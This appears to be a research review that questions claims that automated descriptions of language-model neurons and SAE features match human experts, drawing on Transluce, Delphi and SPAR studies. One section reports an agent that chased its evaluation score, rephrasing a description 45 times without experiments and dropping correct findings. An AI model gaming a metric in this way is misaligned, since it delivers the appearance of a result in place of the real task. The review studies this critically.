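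In their paper on millions of features, Paulo and colleagues report that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all scored about the same. The three may have been equally good, or the scoring may be unable to distinguish between descriptions above a certain quality, so that better ones wouldn't score higher. The researchers suspect that Claude would have done better with a prompt designed for it.

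Atkinson and Feucht describe two more comparisons in their notes on the field. SASC's descriptions, written by GPT-3, scored higher than human ones on BERT features. However, SASC's score doesn't penalise narrow descriptions, and the human labellers presumably weren't trying to maximise it. The MAIA study made a fairer comparison by giving people the same instructions and tools as the agent and having them run the experiments themselves. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions of the artificial neurons to the human ones.

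Most of these comparisons use an automated score to judge the descriptions, but a result from vision models suggests caution about relying on any single score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation scoring to SAE features of image models. A captioning model describes every patch of an image, and a language model uses the captions to write a description of the feature and then predict its activation on each patch. A user study validated this score, but it didn't correlate with established measures of how interpretable such features are, and those measures didn't correlate with one another.

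### One expert, 100 neurons, six hours

The main evidence for the claim that automated descriptions match an expert's is Transluce's comparison. Choi and colleagues had four experts describe several random neurons. They then picked the expert whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a co-author of the paper, to describe 100 more. For each neuron, this expert described one randomly chosen end of the activation range.

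The expert saw the same top-activating texts as the explainer but not the explainer's descriptions. They could also run a draft through the simulator, see its score and try again. They wrote about three descriptions per neuron and took 3.6 minutes over each neuron, or six hours in all. The explainer wrote 25 candidates. For both sides, the group kept the description with the best validation score and compared the winners on new texts:

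| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons on which the automated description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences are statistically significant, although the second is much less so (p = 0.02).

The explainer had an advantage because it wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron and the human wrote three. Extra attempts raise the chance of including the right idea, but also of including a phrase that scores well by luck. Scoring the explainer's best of three would show how much of its lead came from the extra attempts. At the same pace, the human would have needed about 50 hours to write 25 careful descriptions of each of the 100 neurons.

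The working conditions probably favoured the explainer too. An expert can read 20 short excerpts in 3.6 minutes and notice what they have in common, but can't do much more. The expert had the exemplars and the simulator's score to work from. A researcher studying a neuron thoroughly would also write sentences to test a hypothesis, look at weaker activations and check how the neuron affects the output.

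The fine-tuned simulator is a more obvious source of bias, because it was trained on descriptions from a model similar to the one it was scoring. The group therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted without fine-tuning. The gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores fell, so the automated descriptions were still about 11% ahead. Most of the lead therefore doesn't seem to come from wording that suits only the fine-tuned simulator. The check isn't fully independent, because the explainer was still trained on descriptions selected using a fine-tuned simulator.

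Other choices favoured the human. The expert was the best scorer of four and could use the simulator's score to improve each description, so a typical expert without the simulator would probably have done worse. The expert was also an author, which could have raised or lowered the human's scores, because this person knew what kinds of description scored well but had a stake in the method's success.

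The automated descriptions came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, so nobody compared the open explainer with the expert. The open explainer might have beaten the expert by a little more, since it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini in the group's other tests.

The test texts were mostly those that activated the neuron most strongly. This gave the experts and the language model the same advantage, but it limits what the result shows, because an expert who worked out what the neuron does at weaker activations gained nothing by describing it.

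A difference of 0.06 is also small in practice. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the automated and human descriptions both identified the subject and listed some typical words. The automated one, which mentions "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate", scored 0.83. The human one, which mentions "policy", "converge", "training" and a few others, scored 0.74. A reader would learn the same thing from both, yet their scores differ by more than the explainer's average lead.

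The low price of the automated descriptions is a stronger argument for them than their lead over the human expert's. At $50 an hour, 3.6 minutes of an expert's time costs $3. Transluce's pipeline described one end of a neuron for about $0.023. If the two kinds of description are roughly equal in quality, the pipeline is more than a hundred times cheaper.

### What an inspection by hand found

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by looking for faults in Delphi's one-shot descriptions. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared each automated description with one written by a human. A description had to cover most of the feature's activity, take no more than two short sentences, hold up against attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output.

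Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed at least one criterion:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens where the feature responds to paragraph breaks |
| Describes inputs when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | An input pattern for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
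| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and times, where a human needed 14 |

The 38% figure is rough, because with 50 features the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 52%. It also combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. Only two descriptions were plainly false about what the feature responds to. The descriptions of the seven output features may have been accurate about their inputs. They failed because Delphi doesn't look at the tokens that a feature promotes, so a better reading of the exemplars by the explainer would not have fixed them.

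### An agent with a researcher's tools

The pair then built an agent with tools to address each type of failure. It could fetch examples from the feature's whole activation range and texts that don't activate the feature, list the tokens that the feature promotes, steer the model, and score a draft description. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, ran the agent, wrote Delphi's descriptions and acted as judge.

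The most useful tool let the agent test hypotheses by writing four kinds of text: texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ only in the suspected cause, and texts designed to break its current explanation. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video", but the agent's tests with sentences about music videos showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

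In long investigations, the agent would find something important early on and then leave it out of the final description in favour of whatever it had found last. Parkhamchuk and Payne added one tool for saving observations and another for reading them back before the agent wrote its answer, and they report that this consistently helped.

Describing each feature with the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, roughly 8 to 37 times what Transluce paid to describe both ends of a neuron. The agent corrected some of Delphi's failures. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", while the agent found that it responds to nouns connected with television. But the researchers ran the agent on features they had picked because Delphi had failed on them.

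On the 27 features that all three methods described, the agent did no better than Delphi. The human experts, who had used Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering, came last:

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
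| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the humans' detection score (58%) with averages over all three scores for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). When all three scores are averaged for the humans too, they were 14 points behind the agent and 16 behind Delphi. On detection alone, they were 23 and 27 points behind. On embedding, which mainly measures whether a description has the right topic, they were less than two points behind.

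### Why did a fuller description score 59%?

One feature responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The broader human description, that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation is that the judge penalises careful qualifications, but the human descriptions may actually predict less. For this feature, some arithmetic can help decide between the two explanations.

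Every text that contains "so far" fits both descriptions. Delphi's description scored 97.5%, so if active and inactive texts counted equally, the judge must have recognised at least 95% of the active texts with it. Applied correctly, the human description should let the judge recognise those texts too. Its score could then fall to 59% only if the judge also accepted more than three quarters of the inactive texts. Phrases like "thus far" and "to date" are far too rare in ordinary text to explain that many acceptances. Unless somebody had filled the inactive set with such phrases, the judge must have rejected many texts that clearly fit the human description.

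The low score for this feature therefore looks like the judge's failure to apply the description, perhaps because of its wording. In Delphi's standard prompt, as printed by Paulo and colleagues, the judge receives a feature of text, such as "male pronouns", and decides which examples have it. Delphi's descriptions have this form, but a sentence about which token is active inside which phrase does not, and a small model may have trouble using it to answer yes or no about a whole text.

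Listing alternatives in a description doesn't always lower its score. Paulo and colleagues compare two descriptions of a feature that responds to words like "buffer", with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The first was written from the strongest activations, covers only things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. The second was written from examples across the whole range of activations, adds zones, cushions, "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93.

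For another of the SPAR features, the second explanation fits better. The human expert described it as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A judge that couldn't make sense of the description should have scored about 50% by guessing, so these scores suggest that the judge did use the description and that it led the judge away from the active texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description was accurate when they tested it by hand. Both results could be true if the sentences people wrote for the manual test were unlike the texts in the corpus, but a description that works only on such sentences predicts less.

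The feature that anticipates words about applications illustrates a third possibility. The human described this effect on the next token and scored 55%, while Delphi described an input pattern and scored 85.5%. Sorting that many texts correctly makes Delphi's description a fairly good account of when the feature is active, although Parkhamchuk and Payne call automated descriptions of such features wrong. Detection can't measure how well the human description captures the feature's effect on the next token.

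Results for different kinds of feature suggest that wording matters beyond these examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its single most common token. The humans scored about 22 points below the better automated method on the five most concentrated features, and 11 to 17 points below it on the others. The most concentrated features should be the easiest to describe, since one token accounts for at least half of their activation. The experts had every tool available, so they probably noticed that token but lost points for adding what else they had found. This evidence is only suggestive because the group has just five features.

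The small gap in embedding scores fits the same explanation. These scores don't depend on how strictly anyone applies a description's wording, and by this measure the human descriptions apparently had the right subject. But the agent and Delphi had identical embedding scores, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to show important differences.

### Who decided what counts as good?

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human descriptions were better despite their scores, because they account for edge cases, describe effects on the output and set precise limits. Parkhamchuk and Payne had listed these qualities in their criteria, and the experts wrote their descriptions specifically to meet those criteria, so the human descriptions were bound to do well by that standard. Delphi's descriptions had an advantage in the scores, which came from Delphi's own tests and rewarded descriptions in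 Delphi's format.

The criteria are reasonable, but we can't tell whether a description is better from the fact that it meets the criteria it was written to satisfy, or from a low score on a test that ignores half of them. The study had no judge who was independent of both sides.

The pair also take the humans' low scores as weak evidence that features are often too messy for any description to score much higher. Even the best of the three descriptions did average only 77% on the least concentrated features, compared with 92% on the most concentrated ones. But the human scores are not much evidence of a limit, because they were 14 to 16 points lower than the others. Equal scores would have been some evidence of one.

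A simple script that tried several ways of describing each feature and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent, so higher scores than theirs were possible. The script gained more by choosing between attempts than the agent gained by experimenting, which supports the suspicion that much of the improvement in agent systems comes from selection.

### How the agent learned to chase the score

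The agent could score its own drafts with the same kind of test that the researchers used for the final evaluation. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature over five rounds. It then rephrased its description 45 times in a row without running any more experiments, which improved its score by 2%.

In other runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. It rarely steered the model, although the researchers had built the steering tool for the features that Delphi misses most consistently. Steering results didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores, so the agent had no reason to collect them. About 15% of the features were mainly about the output, but the agent described their inputs, as Delphi did.

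The researchers also contributed to this process, because each time they revised the agent's instructions and checked the scores, the descriptions became more like Delphi's. The agent's final scores correlated closely with Delphi's across features (r = 0.81). Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method.

People also revise their descriptions to raise the score when they can see it. Transluce's expert did this with the simulator's score, and lost to the explainer by only 0.06. The SPAR experts wrote for human readers and lost heavily. The two studies differ in nearly everything else, including the subject model, the kind of component and the judge, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the results are what we would expect if the gap between humans and machines depended mostly on whether the human was writing to score well.

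Scores of existing descriptions agree with human ratings to some extent, and agreement is better when people and models do exactly the same task. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) leaves out descriptions and has people or a model pick out the text that doesn't belong among several that activate a feature. Over 56 features, the rank correlation between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85, though the features were mostly easier for people to interpret than for the model. So a language model can be a decent stand-in for a human judge when nobody has tuned anything to its scores, which is no longer true once an agent makes 45 attempts to raise its score.

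### What "expert level" has meant

Transluce claimed only that its automated descriptions are similar in quality to an expert's on automated metrics, and the experiment supports that. A language model predicted a neuron's strongest activations slightly better with the best of 25 automated descriptions than with the best of about three written by an expert, who spent under four minutes on each neuron and ran no experiments.

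None of the comparisons shows that automated descriptions are as good as what an expert could write with more time. The SPAR study gave experts a full set of tools to test this, but its judge apparently could not use at least some of what they wrote. The comparisons also do not show that people can do as much with an automated description as with a human one. Nobody has repeated the 2023 comparison, in which humans did better, with the same contractors, neurons and judge, so it is unknown how much of the change since then comes from better explainers.

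The limited claim may be enough for labelling millions of features, because no expert will ever spend four minutes on each. The limitation matters more when researchers intend to rely on a few descriptions, for example to decide which features to edit, because the alternative is then an afternoon of an expert's work.

### A fairer trial

A fairer trial would give experts and an agent the same components and tools. Experts would get half an hour per component, enough to read weaker activations, write test sentences and try steering. The agent would get a comparable budget. At $50 an hour, an expert's half hour costs $25, which would pay for about 15 of the most expensive runs of the SPAR agent. If an agent needed only one run, its lower cost could count as an advantage, but the trial should record cost separately from quality.

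Before judging, a third party would rewrite all the descriptions in the same format and with the same length limit, without adding or removing content. This would stop judges from recognising a description's author by its style. It would also remove the problem that may have caused the description of "so far" to fail.

The judges would be experts who don't know who wrote each description. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but *Beyond Top Activations* warns that they may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge, which is the difference at issue. Besides choosing the description they prefer, the judges would use each one to predict which texts activate the component. The texts would cover the whole activation range and include some that don't activate the component but resemble those that do. The judges would then predict how raising or lowering the component's activation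 changes the output.

Some components have no pattern to describe. The odd-one-out test could identify these in advance, because it doesn't need a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people found the odd text 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other texts came from the top of the activation range. If people can't find the odd text at all for some component, a poor description of that component isn't evidence that the person or model who wrote it is bad at describing components.

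A trial also needs about 200 components to have a good chance of detecting that judges prefer one side's descriptions 60% of the time. At half an hour per component, writing the descriptions would take 100 hours of expert time, compared with six in Transluce's study. That is a lot of time, but reasonable for testing a claim that so much work depends on.

In the last part, researchers would do a real task, such as finding the features behind a known fault in a model. Some would use the human descriptions, some the automated ones, and some descriptions that had been shuffled between features. Their success rates and working times would show whether either kind of description helps, and whether the difference between the two is worth paying for.

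*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns language models that learn to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Three experts on the subject rated how interpretable and how helpful 54 automatically generated hypotheses were, without knowing which method had produced each one. Twenty hypotheses came from single SAE features, 20 from groups of features, and 14 from a language model's summaries.

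The hypotheses from groups of features scored substantially higher than those from single features on both ratings. The summaries also did well, probably because they described strategies that play out over a long stretch of the game. An automatic score predicted the experts' judgement of single features with 85% accuracy for interpretability but only 75% for helpfulness. Experts can evidently understand a description without finding it useful, which a comparison based on detection or simulation would not show. The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses help to make predictions, first with language models as judges and then with people. The blind ratings would have compared human and automated work directly if the study had included a fourth set of hypotheses, written by experts from the same games.
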